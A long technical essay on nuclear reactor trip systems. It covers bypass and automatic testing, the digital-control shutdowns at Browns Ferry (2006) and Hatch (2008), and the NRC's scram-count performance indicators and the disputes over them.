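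Its product also shows how a bypass works in a de-energise-to-trip system. Technicians connect a portable box to the channel's cabinet, and a switch on the box feeds power to the relay that would otherwise drop out and signal a trip. An alarm alerts the operators that someone can now bypass the channel. The box can bypass up to ten trip signals in one channel, with a separate switch for each. While a switch is on, its signal cannot reach the vote even if the sensor loses power, so the circuit is not fail-safe during the bypass. After the test, the technicians unplug the box, leaving no active part of it in place that could fail.

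### Tests that run automatically

Digital protection systems can do much of this work without a technician, which should reduce both handling errors and time in bypass. But Jhee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic* that an operator still has to start existing automatic testers, and that the channel generally has to be in bypass while they run.

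They propose putting the test inside the chip that makes the channel's trip decision. At set intervals, the chip reads the current measurement and the setpoint and calculates a false reading just beyond the setpoint:

*X*_test = *X* + *M* × *K*

Here *X* is the current reading, *M* is the margin between it and the setpoint, and *K* is a factor greater than 1. If the reading is 100, the setpoint is 110 and *K* is 1.1, the test value is 111. The comparison circuit should respond with a trip signal. The chip checks that it did and sends the result to a maintenance panel.

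The chip tags the test value and the resulting output to keep the test's trip signal from reaching the vote. Only the test circuit accepts tagged outputs. Real readings carry no tag and go to the vote as usual, so the channel would not need a bypass.

Jhee and colleagues tested the sequence only in simulation, with a simplified stand-in for the protection logic. The simulation completed every step, but it could not show that the tag keeps test signals separate on a real chip, which they leave for later work. That separation matters most for both kinds of failure. If a fault stripped the tag from a test signal, the channel would send a spurious trip signal to the vote. If a fault attached the tag to a real signal, the test circuit would absorb it and the channel would not respond to the danger. Four channels with the same chip design could share either fault. The test also starts after the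 sensor, so it would never detect a sensor stuck at a normal reading.

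## Shutdowns caused by digital controls and plant networks

A failed controller on an ordinary pump or valve can cause a trip that voting does not stop, because the readings are true. Many of these controllers are now small computers that share a data network, so one fault can stop several machines that look independent.

### Browns Ferry Unit 3, August 2006

On 19 August 2006, Unit 3 at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a boiling-water reactor, lost both of the recirculation pumps that drive water through its core. According to the NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), the controllers for the variable-frequency drives that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding. A controller for the condensate demineralisers, which purify the water on its way back to the reactor, had failed at the same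 time. The operators scrammed the reactor manually, as the plant's procedure for losing recirculation flow required. The drives worked again after the operators switched the control power off and on and reset the controllers.

Each pump had its own drive, and the demineraliser controller had a built-in backup, but all of this equipment shared the plant network. The plant's investigators concluded that too much traffic on the network had made the drive controllers fail.

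According to the NRC, every device on a basic Ethernet network receives the messages that other devices broadcast and has to spend time reading them, even those meant for another machine. A faulty device that transmits without stopping can cause a data storm, which keeps the others so busy that they respond late or lock up. The Browns Ferry network carried 10 megabits per second. The shortest Ethernet message takes up 672 bits, counting the gap between messages, so the network could deliver nearly 15,000 messages a second, leaving a controller about 67 millionths of a second to deal with each one. When staff tested the drive controllers, the controllers failed at traffic levels that the existing network could reach.

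In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) said it had not conclusively determined where the traffic came from. The agency ruled out an attack because the control network was physically and electrically separate from any network that reached outside the plant. *"Data storm" blamed for nuclear-plant shutdown*, a news report, points to the demineraliser controller as the apparent source, but the manufacturer thought the controller's failure was more likely a symptom of the storm. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist quoted by IT World Canada, suspected faulty networking code in the controllers.

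Before restarting, staff disconnected the drives from the network and did the same at Unit 2. They then installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching each vulnerable controller, whatever its source.

The scram was the right response, even though it began with a data fault. In a boiling-water reactor, more steam in the core means less power, because steam slows neutrons less well than water does and slow neutrons are the most likely to split uranium. A rise in power makes more steam a moment later, which brings the power down again. When the water moves slowly, this correction arrives late, and the power can swing up and down. According to the NRC's letter, the reactor was at 40 per cent power when the operators shut it down. It may have been running at higher power before the pumps stopped, since slower water boils more and so reduces power.

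Whatever had caused the pump failure, the operators could not know whether swings were about to start. Even if only one in a hundred episodes of unchecked swings caused a $10 billion accident, and a false trip cost $2 million, tripping would be the cheaper choice whenever the chance of swings was above 2 per cent. The NRC wrote that the event "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems", which is true of the network failure but not of the decision to trip.

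Firewalls do not protect the two pumps from other shared causes. In May 2014 a brief interruption of power stopped both pumps on the same unit, according to the Times Free Press article *TVA Browns Ferry nuclear reactor shuts down after pumps fail*. That time the reactor tripped automatically after the water level fell by about 40 inches, with 13 feet of water still above the fuel.

### Hatch Unit 2, March 2008

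The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes how Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia lost its feedwater at full power on 7 March 2008. The reactor tripped automatically when the water level fell to 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. The level kept falling, and at 35 inches below zero two backup pumping systems started automatically. They restored the level after it had reached about 60 inches below zero, which still left about 90 inches of water above the fuel. The flow from one backup system oscillated until the operators took manual control of it.

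The plant did not know at first why the feedwater had stopped. Three months later, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) traced the event to a software update that an engineer had installed on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update synchronised the data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well.

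Krebs, citing a report to the NRC, wrote that the safety systems misread the missing data as a drop in the cooling water, which would make the trip spurious. The NRC's notice describes a real drop. This is more believable, because missing data would hardly produce a reading that fell past 3, 35 and 60 inches and then recovered when the pumps started. Both accounts can be partly right if the control system responded to the reset data by cutting off the feedwater, and the protection system then measured the falling level correctly. In that case the reactor needed to trip, although a routine update on an office computer had caused the problem.

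Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, knew that some business and control computers could exchange data in both directions. Its spokeswoman told Krebs that staff had found the link while looking for cyber vulnerabilities but had not fixed it before the trip. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it would synchronise the two systems or that restarting one would reset the other. After the trip, the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected machines.

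The shutdown lasted 48 hours. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Krebs that replacement power costs a utility about $1 million a day. At that rate, the shutdown cost about $2 million, similar to a false trip that requires no repairs.

### Where the fault is decides whether voting helps

A digital fault can shut down a reactor through ordinary control equipment, one protection channel, or software that all the protection channels share.

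| Location of the fault | What the protection channels signal | Effect of 2oo4 voting | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control equipment | A real disturbance, correctly | None | Redundant controllers, separate networks |
| One protection channel | One false signal | Prevents the trip | Quick repair |
| Software in all the channels | The same false signal four times | None | Different software in each channel |

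Browns Ferry and Hatch were both failures of control equipment. Such failures also cause many less unusual trips, and the digital part is often incidental. The NRC found that Hatch Unit 1 tripped on 22 November 2008 because a power supply in a valve controller failed. In a 2024 inspection report, the NRC attributed a scram at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to degraded communication cables in a transfer-trip system. Such a system sends a signal along a cable to open electrical breakers elsewhere, and old wiring can corrupt that signal as easily as bad code can.

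Two later events show why a sudden equipment failure is weak evidence of a digital fault. In September 2025 operators tripped a boiling-water reactor by hand from 70 per cent power after it lost both recirculation pumps, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025). The water level fell far enough to close isolation valves, as designed. In February 2026 the crew of another boiling-water reactor, which was starting up at 1 per cent power, scrammed it as their procedure required when equipment outside the safety systems did not respond as expected, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026). From the control room, both events would look much the same whether the cause was a data storm, a blown fuse or a stuck valve. The procedures for such events depend on the plant's condition, so the crew does not have to work out the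 cause first.

False signals in the protection system can also arise without a digital fault. On 11 August 2007, the neutron monitors at Browns Ferry Unit 1 tripped the reactor from full power. According to the NRC, a sensing line had probably come loose from an instrument that measures recirculation flow, so the monitors received a false low reading. In reactors of this type, the power level that triggers a trip falls as the flow falls, so normal power exceeded the lowered limit. The loose line presumably affected at least two channels.

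Identical software could make all four channels signal falsely at once, even if they share no pipe or wire. Suppose a programming error makes a channel signal falsely once a century. If the four channels did so independently, the formula 12*L*²*T* would give one spurious trip in about 900,000 years. If all four ran the same program and failed together, the reactor would trip about once a century.

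### What software should do when data goes missing

In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, a channel that loses power counts as a vote for a trip. Software has no such default, so its designers have to decide what a channel does when a reading disappears. The channel can vote to trip, drop out of the vote, or keep using the last value it received.

Keeping the last value for long is dangerous because a frozen reading at a normal level looks healthy. The other two choices protect against either missed trips or spurious ones, but not both. If a network fault cuts off the data to two of the four channels, counting missing data as a trip signal shuts the reactor down immediately and unnecessarily. Dropping the two channels from the vote keeps the reactor running, but both remaining channels must then signal a trip (2oo2). With the earlier value of *q* = 0.01, this pair would miss a real danger about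 1 time in 50.

Dropping the first channel that loses its data and counting any later one as tripped works better than applying either rule to every loss. After two losses, the remaining two channels vote 1oo2, which misses a danger 1 time in 10,000, and a third loss trips the reactor. Babcock & Wilcox plants use the same arrangement when two channels fail. It does not help if a fault removes all four readings at once. In that case the software should trip the reactor, because no channel is left to detect a danger.

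### Estimating how often digital protection will trip falsely

The rate of shared software faults is the hardest part to estimate, because the studies of digital equipment described earlier give no rate for false trips.

Operating experience can at least set an upper limit on the rate of false trips caused by shared software. If a type of system runs for *N* reactor-years without such a trip, the true rate is below about 3/*N* per reactor-year with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per reactor per century would take 300 reactor-years without a trip, or 25 years of operation at the twelve plants with Eagle-21 equipment.

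Even if those plants had no trips from shared software faults in the 196 reactor-years that Eide reviewed, the rate could still be as high as one in 65 reactor-years. At $2 million a trip, that would cost an owner about $31,000 a year per reactor. American reactors have about 0.45 scrams a year each, so these trips would make up around 3 per cent of the total. An owner could accept this uncertainty if false trips were the only concern.

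Digital systems can also operate other equipment by mistake, and some of those mistakes are worse than a trip. A valve that opens when it should stay shut can drain water from the reactor. One processor may control several such devices, so they could all act at once. Analysts therefore also examine the design, assuming first that each output acts wrongly, and then that everything under the same processor or software acts wrongly with it. They check whether the plant's safety analysis already covers the result. If it does not, the designers have to split the functions between processors or add an independent block.

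Browns Ferry shows why this tracing has to include the network. An analyst who considered the two pump drives separately from the water purifiers would have had no reason to expect all of them to fail together.

### What the rules require

The main American rule here is that credible failures in other systems must not prevent the safety systems from doing their job. The NRC cited this rule to Congress after Browns Ferry and said it also applies to networks inside the safety systems. The agency also reviews designs to make sure no modem or other link lets an outside network reach a safety system.

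The rule covers failures to trip, and the safety systems at Browns Ferry worked as designed, so the event did not show a breach even though a data fault had shut the reactor down. Two members of the House of Representatives, Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, objected to how the NRC had handled the event. Electricity Forum's *2006 Shutdown Spurs Call For Investigation of Nuclear Cybersecurity* quotes their letter. NRC staff had decided not to investigate the failure as a cybersecurity incident, partly because the failed equipment was "non-safety". The NRC replied that its inspectors had reviewed the event in detail and that it was writing new cybersecurity rules. Both positions are reasonable. The classification is correct in that the reactor could shut down safely without this equipment, but it does not reflect how often the equipment will force a shutdown, and each shutdown carries some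 risk.

No single method of separating plant networks would have prevented both shutdowns. A one-way link has only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so office computers can read plant data but cannot send anything back. NRC guidance from 2010 describes layered networks in which data flows outward from the most protected layers. A one-way link would have stopped the reset at Hatch, which travelled from the business network into the controls, but not the data storm at Browns Ferry, which was inside the control network. Browns Ferry needed limits on traffic between devices on the same network, which the firewalls supplied.

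Removing the connection altogether is the safest method, but engineers lose the live data they wanted the network for. The connections were also common. *TVA Needs to Address Weaknesses in Control Systems and Networks* (May 2008), from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that TVA's corporate network was linked to networks that controlled its equipment. The review covered TVA's control systems in general, so this does not contradict the NRC's finding about the Browns Ferry network.

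### Whether digital controls cause more trips than they prevent

Older controls had hidden connections too. In 1988 a fuse blew at Hatch Unit 2, the reactor that the software update shut down twenty years later. The fuse fed twelve instruments, including four controllers for the condensate and feedwater systems, and the feedwater pumps stopped. The plant's report *Feedwater Controller Failure Causes Reactor Scram on Low Water Level* (1988) describes how a single failed controller tripped Hatch's other reactor the same year.

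Digital controls can remove this kind of weakness because several controllers can do the same job and compare results. Suppose a single older controller fails once in ten years and trips the reactor each time. Three controllers that vote 2oo3, with 5 per cent of their failures shared, would cause a trip only about once in 200 years. The new equipment also brings new faults, such as data storms and bad updates. If these cause *N* trips a year, the upgrade reduces trips as long as:

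0.005 + *N* < 0.1

So the new faults would have to trip the reactor more than about once in ten and a half years to cancel the benefit.

The real value of *N* is uncertain, but it is probably lower than that. If Browns Ferry and Hatch were the only American shutdowns from network faults between 2006 and 2008, the rate was about one per 150 reactor-years. This estimate could be too low, because some plants had no such networks and investigators may have missed some cases. It could also be too high, because those years stand out for having had the two events. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, at one per 15 reactor-years, the upgrade would still prevent more trips than it caused.

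The calculation covers only trips that start in the controller. A better controller cannot prevent a trip when a pump breaks, unless it can reduce power fast enough to keep the reactor running. The Idaho National Laboratory report on fault tolerance proposed controls that do this after a feedwater pump stops. Automatic power reductions do not always prevent a scram. At Hatch Unit 2 in June 2009, the turbine's control processor cut the generator's load in response to a high temperature in the generator's cooling water, and the reactor scrammed, according to Southern Nuclear's *Main Generator Runback Due to High Stator Water Cooling Water Temperature* (2009).

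A digital failure can also make recovery harder. After a scram at a boiling-water reactor in November 2007, the crew could not restore the digital feedwater system or keep a backup pump running, and an emergency pump had to supply the water, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 29, 2007* (2007). A trip like that carries more risk than one caused by a bad sensor. An upgrade that halved the number of trips could therefore make a plant less safe if the remaining trips were more than twice as dangerous on average.

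## Counting scrams as a measure of safety

A regulator can count a plant's trips far more easily than it can measure how dangerous each one was. Since April 2000 the NRC has used the count as one of the performance indicators in its Reactor Oversight Process, which determines how closely it watches each American reactor. All the plants voluntarily send in the data every quarter.

### What the indicator counts

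The indicator is the number of unplanned scrams in the previous four quarters, adjusted for how long the reactor ran:

value = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

Critical hours are the hours in which the reactor sustained a chain reaction. A reactor with 80 per cent availability runs for roughly 7,000 hours a year, so the value is close to the number of scrams per year of operation.

The reporting rules are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the trade body NEI wrote with NRC staff. A scram is unplanned unless it was an intended part of a test or a normal procedure. Manual and automatic scrams count equally, whether or not they were needed.

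The guideline excludes from the scram count a shutdown ahead of a tornado or a range fire that threatens the power lines. It also excludes a manual scram at or below 35 per cent power that completes a planned shutdown under normal procedures. A crew with a developing fault can therefore sometimes reduce power in an orderly way and then scram without adding to the scram count. If power falls by more than 20 per cent within 72 hours of the crew finding the fault, the event usually goes into a separate indicator for unplanned power changes, which has a limit of 6, compared with 3 for scrams.

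The indicator is meant to show how often something upsets the plant, so it does not measure whether the protection system worked. At Salem in 1983, the reactor twice failed to trip automatically and had to be tripped manually. Today's rules would count these events as two ordinary scrams. With 8,000 critical hours, the indicator would be 1.8, well inside the acceptable range, and the NRC would have to learn of the failures from its inspectors or other reports.

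### Where the limits come from

The NRC sorts the values into four colour bands.

| Band | Value | Scrams in 8,000 critical hours | What the band means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | The plant corrects its own problems |
| White | above 3.0 | 4 to 6 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | above 6.0 | 7 to 28 | The NRC has to take specific action |
| Red | above 25.0 | 29 or more | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

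With 8,000 critical hours, three scrams give a value of 2.6 and four give 3.5, so the fourth scram changes the plant's colour even though it is no more dangerous than the third. The value covers four quarters, so that scram counts towards it for about a year.

The result also depends on running time. Three scrams are enough for a white rating if the reactor ran for much less than 7,000 hours. At about 2,300 hours, a single scram would be enough, so the NRC displays no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours.

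The limit of 3 comes from comparing plants with one another. According to the NRC's technical basis for the indicators, NEI supplied each plant's highest recorded value, and the staff chose a round number that about 95 per cent of the plants stayed under. They rejected the average plus two standard deviations because a few very poor plants would have raised both figures and loosened the limit for everyone. A white result therefore means that a plant is unusual compared with the others. The staff also checked the limit in their risk models, and reaching 3 would have raised a plant's core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

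The higher limits come from the increases in core damage frequency given earlier, 1 in 100,000 a year for the limit of 6 and 1 in 10,000 a year for the limit of 25. The NRC would not normally let an owner make a permanent change to a plant that raised this frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and its staff reasoned that uncorrected poor performance amounts to a permanent change.

### How much a colour reveals

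Four scrams in a year is a small number by which to judge a plant. If scrams occur at random and a reactor averages 0.45 a year, the recent American rate, its chance of four or more in a year is about 1 in 840, so very few ordinary plants turn white through bad luck. But a plant that averages 1.8 a year, four times that rate, has only an 11 per cent chance of reaching four, so it would stay green in about nine years out of ten.

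The limit is like a setpoint placed far from normal operation. A limit of 1, which two scrams in 8,000 hours would exceed, would catch the bad plant in 54 per cent of years. It would also turn about 7.5 per cent of ordinary reactors white each year, or around seven in the American fleet. The NRC has kept the limit at 3 while the average scram rate has fallen, so the indicator now misses more and gives fewer false alarms than it did at first.

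When the NRC designed the indicators, its staff tried them on 17 reactors that senior managers had already rated, from superior performers such as Callaway in Missouri to plants on the agency's watch list. As a group, the indicators could generally separate the poor plants from the superior ones but were less good at identifying average plants. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures agreed best with the managers' ratings, ahead of the scram count. This is a weak test, since the ratings could have been wrong, but it gives little reason to treat the scram count alone as a measure of how well a plant is run.

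### The dispute over manual scrams

On 28 March 2000, five days before the new oversight process began, senior NRC and industry managers met to discuss an objection to counting manual scrams. Some industry representatives argued that doing so would send the wrong message to managers and operators. An operator who knew that a manual scram would worsen the plant's figures might hesitate when one was needed.

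The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defines these as shutdowns in response to abnormal conditions, by any means, that take the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the first step to reduce the reaction. The new measure would not mention scrams, and it would count a shutdown the same way whether the operator pressed the scram button or drove the rods in quickly by other means.

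A working group of NRC staff, NEI managers and industry representatives organised a six-month trial that began in October 2000. The volunteer plants reported both the old and new measures, and the NRC kept judging them by the old one. The NRC counted 13 plants, and its list includes 21 reactors, among them both units at Salem and both at Hatch. The group had agreed in advance to check whether the two measures gave the same data, how accurately plants could report the new one, how much extra work it caused, and whether it reduced the risk of unintended consequences without creating others.

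Over the six months, the plants reported the same eight scrams under both measures, according to the NRC (2002). Eight events are too few to show much, so the staff also reviewed all 92 scrams that American plants had reported in 2000. They judged that 13 of these, about 14 per cent, would probably have gone unreported under the replacement. If the replacement did leave out 14 per cent of scrams, a trial with eight scrams would still show no difference about 30 per cent of the time.

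A simple clarification of the rules would have restored six of the 13 scrams to the count. The working group tried to write one for the other seven but could not find wording that was both simple and effective. Missing seven scrams out of 92 would hardly affect a national average. It matters more for a single reactor, because one scram can decide its colour rating. Unclear wording would also give the operator a reason to argue that a reactor's fourth scram did not count.

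In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the old indicator. Apart from the missing scrams, its main reason was that the replacement did "not resolve this concern" about hesitant operators. It also said that the new measure would probably increase any potential for unintended consequences.

### Why the replacement would not have helped

Let *P* be the burden that one more counted event puts on the plant through extra inspections and embarrassment, and let *a* be the chance that the automatic system will trip the reactor if the operators wait.

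Under the NRC's count, a manual scram brings a penalty of *P* and waiting brings an average penalty of *a* × *P*, so waiting reduces the expected penalty by (1 − *a*) × *P*. The replacement would leave this difference unchanged, because a crew that shut the reactor down quickly would still incur *P*, and a crew that kept running would still incur it only if the automatic system acted. The 15-minute rule might even have added a reason to go slowly, since a shutdown that took 20 minutes would not have counted.

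The formula also helps show when the incentive is dangerous. If pressure is climbing towards its setpoint, *a* is close to 1 and waiting saves almost nothing. Waiting saves the most when an automatic trip is unlikely. Often a trip is unlikely because nothing is seriously wrong, but sometimes it is because the automatic system is not well suited to detecting the danger, and then the plant depends on its operators. Written procedures limit the harm. At Browns Ferry in 2006, the procedure required a scram, so the operators had no real choice. The count can influence a decision most where the procedure leaves it to the operators' judgement.

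The penalty adds to the cost of a false trip in the earlier rule for when a trip is worth it. If a white result cost the owner another $1 million, an illustrative figure, the threshold for tripping would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,300, which is a small shift compared with the uncertainty about what a missed danger costs.

One more scram would also rarely change the colour. At 0.45 scrams a year, only about 1 per cent of reactors have had exactly three scrams in the past year, one short of white. In 2000, when there were 92 scrams among roughly a hundred reactors, the share was about 5 per cent. A manager who dislikes every addition to the count, whatever the colour, would put operators under pressure more often, and that was closer to what the industry said it feared.

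### Whether operators have ever held back

Neither of the NRC's papers on the dispute includes a case in which an operator delayed a scram to protect the plant's figures. The 2002 paper describes such delays as a possibility people had suggested. The industry's argument, as the NRC records it, was also about what could happen.

Manual scrams are still common even though scrams are counted as a measure of safety. Operators started 315, or 40 per cent, of the 779 American scrams that NukeWorker has logged since 2011. The log cannot show whether operators would have started more without the count, because it does not record scrams that they decided against.

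One possible test is whether operators scram by hand less often at reactors that already have three scrams, since only those reactors would turn white with the next one. But the numbers are too small to tell. If every reactor had the average rate, fewer than one at a time would have three scrams, and about two or three manual scrams would be expected from the whole group in 15 years. Even if there were none, chance could explain it.

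Inspectors could learn more from individual events, for example by checking whether an automatic trip came after the crew already had good reason to act, but this evidence would still be hard to interpret. In the leak described earlier, the crew started a second pump and decided against a trip for technical reasons, and the decision turned out well. A crew worried about the count could have made the same decision and recorded the same reasons. The case that the indicator deters operators from tripping the reactor therefore rests on a plausible incentive, which is probably weak compared with the lost sales, and no documented example has come up in the dispute.

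### Counting only automatic trips

Canada avoids the problem by leaving manual trips out. Plants report to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's regulator, on a form titled *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*. It uses the same formula and 7,000 hours as the American indicator but includes only unplanned automatic trips.

In the notation above, a manual trip then carries no penalty and waiting carries a penalty of *a* × *P*, so the operators gain by tripping the reactor themselves. They gain most when an automatic trip looks certain, which is when an early manual trip is most likely to be right. This would be the better rule if the only aim were to keep the count from discouraging caution.

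An automatic-only count is a worse measure of how often things go wrong. By NukeWorker's figures, it would leave out two in five American scrams, including the one at Browns Ferry in 2006. A plant could also improve its figure without having fewer upsets if its operators got better at scramming the reactor before the automatic system did. Two plants with identical equipment and faults could therefore have quite different counts.

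The NRC wants the indicator to track events that could start an accident, and a manual scram after a pump failure is as informative about those events as an automatic one. A regulator could record both kinds but apply its limits only to automatic scrams. This would remove the penalty for manual scrams, although managers would still see the full count.

### Scrams with complications

The plain count also gives a smooth scram the same weight as one in which the cooling equipment fails, although the second is much riskier. The NRC has had a separate indicator for the harder cases from the start. It originally counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal way of removing heat, through the main feedwater pumps and the condenser that turns steam back into water.

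The 2000 trial exposed a fault in this indicator. Past records suggested that the volunteer plants would have about 2.4 such events in six months. They reported two under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although both should have counted under either. The revised definition counted an event if the normal cooling path was unavailable, whichever path the operators used, so a crew had nothing to gain by avoiding the backup equipment. The NRC adopted the revised wording.

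Disputes about the definition continued, and in July 2007 the NRC replaced the indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications". After each scram, plant staff use a flow chart to check whether the rods went in, whether pressure stayed under control (or, in a pressurised-water reactor, whether the turbine tripped), whether the emergency circuits kept their power, whether emergency water injection started, whether main feedwater remained available, and whether the crew needed further emergency procedures. A plant with more than one complicated scram in four quarters is rated white. There is no yellow or red band, because the NRC could not tie the number directly to risk.

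The NRC tested the new indicator on past events before adopting it. In its samples from 2003 to 2006, the indicator identified every scram that the agency had classed as an accident precursor or examined in a special inspection, where the records were detailed enough. On industry data for 1995 to 2000, it would have rated about 5 per cent of plants white.

### The 2026 proposal to drop it

The industry now wants to abolish this indicator. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), NEI argues that every complicated scram is already in the main scram count, and that NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway, so they learn nothing new from the indicator. NEI also argues that the indicator's limit has no basis in risk calculations and that the indicator causes arguments. Of the eight questions about the indicators that plants have sent to the NRC since 2022, four concerned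 this one. The paper adds that the 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order direct the NRC to remove duplicate work.

The two indicators only partly duplicate each other. A reactor with two complicated scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a value of 1.8 on the main indicator, which is green, but the complications indicator turns white. If the NRC dropped the second indicator, that reactor would look the same as one with two trips from bad sensors. Riti's argument that inspections would still distinguish the two reactors is stronger. How well inspections could replace the indicator depends on the inspections, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes a 38 per cent cut in routine inspection hours.

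The objection that the indicator merely confirms known events also applies to the main scram count, since inspectors know about those scrams before the quarterly figures arrive. The indicator does differ from the main count in lacking a risk basis, but only for the upper bands, because the main count's limit of 3 also came from looking for outliers.

Plants and the NRC have disputed whether particular scrams were complicated. The NRC decided that a scram at Wolf Creek in Kansas was complicated and that one at Robinson in South Carolina was not. More recently, NRC staff had to rule on a March 2024 scram at Waterford in Louisiana. But four such questions have come up since 2022, about one a year for the whole country, which is a modest burden.

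Riti's best evidence concerns the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor whose emergency cooling is passive. The criteria for a complicated scram were written around plants that depend on pumps, so an AP1000 scram can count as complicated when little is wrong. Changing the criteria for that design would fix this and keep the indicator for the other reactors. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) lists such a proposal for Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle in Georgia, on hold until the agency deals with the request to abolish the indicator.

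The industry's position on the main count has also changed. In 2000 its representatives wanted to replace the main count because it included manual scrams. Riti argues that the other indicator can be dropped because the main count covers "all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic".

According to Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026), the NRC had planned a comprehensive review of its indicators but has narrowed this to a case-by-case review. At that meeting, on 23 April 2026, the agency acknowledged receiving NEI's paper and took no position on it. Its log of the same date lists the proposal as "Under Review", and the agenda in NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) scheduled a discussion of the status of the industry's papers for 23 July.

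## Economic pressure to trip less often

Each trip costs an owner at least $2 million in lost sales, so owners would want fewer trips even if the NRC did not count them. The effect on safety depends on how they reduce trips. Some methods remove the causes of false trips, while others make the protection system slower or less sensitive.

### What each method does to the safety margin

Better equipment prevents trips without changing the protection system or its setpoints. The plant has fewer upsets if pumps fail less often or a second controller takes over when the first one stops. American plants concentrated on "single point vulnerabilities", parts whose failure can shut down the reactor on its own. According to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), this work explains part of the long fall in trips.

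Filters and time delays stop false signals that last only a moment, such as an electrical spike or the pressure wave from a closing valve. A channel with a delay signals only if the reading stays past the setpoint *s* for a time τ. In a real emergency the reading keeps rising during that time. If it rises at a rate *r*, it reaches *s* + *r*τ before the channel responds, so the delay uses as much margin as raising the setpoint by *r*τ. A half-second delay uses 10 pounds per square inch (psi) of margin if the pressure rises by 20 psi a second, but only 0.5 psi if it rises by 1 psi a second. Delays therefore suit quantities that change slowly and are a poor choice for the neutron level, which can surge in less than a second.

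Removing a trip altogether prevents every false trip from that signal. It doesn't reduce the safety margin if another signal always reaches its setpoint first, but analysts can show this only for the accidents they considered. The plant also loses a backup. On the earlier figures for two independent sets of four channels, removing one set makes a failure to trip 2,000 times more likely for any danger that both would have detected.

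Moving a setpoint closer to the limit reduces the margin unless the owner first reduces the allowance for instrument error. A more accurate sensor needs a smaller allowance, so its setpoint can move closer to the limit with no greater chance of missing a dangerous condition. A new calculation can also reduce the allowance, and the regulator then has to judge whether the calculation is more accurate or only more lenient.

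### When the setpoint limits power

A setpoint can reduce a reactor's output without causing a trip, because the reactor has to run far enough below it to avoid tripping on ordinary fluctuations. One example is the CANDU trip for excess power, which must have a 98 per cent chance of acting in time. Pitre and Laratta explain that its setpoint has to change in proportion to the power that would cause dryout, in which the fuel gets too hot to cool properly. If that power falls by 5 per cent, the setpoint has to fall by 5 per cent too.

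Ageing can lower a reactor's trip setpoint. The tubes that hold the fuel in a CANDU reactor slowly widen, and more of the water then flows around the fuel instead of through it. If this lowered the setpoint by 5 per cent and the operators reduced power by the same proportion to avoid false trips, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose 438,000 MWh a year. At $52 per MWh, that is about $23 million, roughly the cost of nine two-day trips.

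The owner can recover some of this loss by reducing the uncertainty in the calculation. In a simplified case with one detector and normally distributed errors, a 98 per cent chance of tripping in time requires a setpoint about 2.05 standard deviations below the dryout power. Reducing the standard deviation from 3 to 2 per cent narrows that gap from about 6 to about 4 per cent and recovers roughly $9 million a year. This gives the owner a good reason to improve the measurements, but also an incentive to make optimistic assumptions about their accuracy.

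Browns Ferry Unit 1 lost output in August 2007 when a false flow reading lowered the setpoint and the reactor tripped. A fixed setpoint would have kept the reactor running that day, but it would also have given less protection whenever the flow really was low.

### How American scrams fell

In March 1979 an accident partly melted the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In response, the NRC inspected plants more closely and demanded better training and control rooms. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares operating experience among them. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that both organisations set out to reduce scrams through better maintenance and operator training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

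NEI reports that the median American plant had 7.3 automatic scrams in 1980 and none in 2000. Its count of all unplanned trips across the fleet starts in 1988:

| Year | Unplanned trips, all American reactors |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 |
| 1992 | 203 |
| 1996 | 138 |
| 2000 | 92 |
| 2004 | 87 |
| 2008 | 71 |
| 2012 | 62 |
| 2016 | 52 |
| 2018 | 44 |

The number of trips fell by 195 between 1988 and 1997, and by about 50 over the next two decades. Owners had 241 fewer trips in 2018 than in 1988, which at $2 million to $7 million per trip was worth between $0.5 billion and $1.7 billion a year at today's prices.

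Fewer trips explain only part of the rise in output. The median plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output it could produce, rose from 62.7 per cent in 1980 to 91.1 per cent in 2000. Avoiding 7.3 two-day trips a year would add only 4 of those 28 percentage points. Refuelling outages now take about a third as long as in 1990, which was probably more important.

David and colleagues examined the early part of the decline in more detail. They followed 47 reactors that were running before 1976 through 5,349 operating spells, the periods between one outage and the next, from 1976 to 1991. Multiplying out their figures gives the rates in the last four rows of this table:

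| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a spell, days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Unplanned outages per year of running | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| From equipment failure | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
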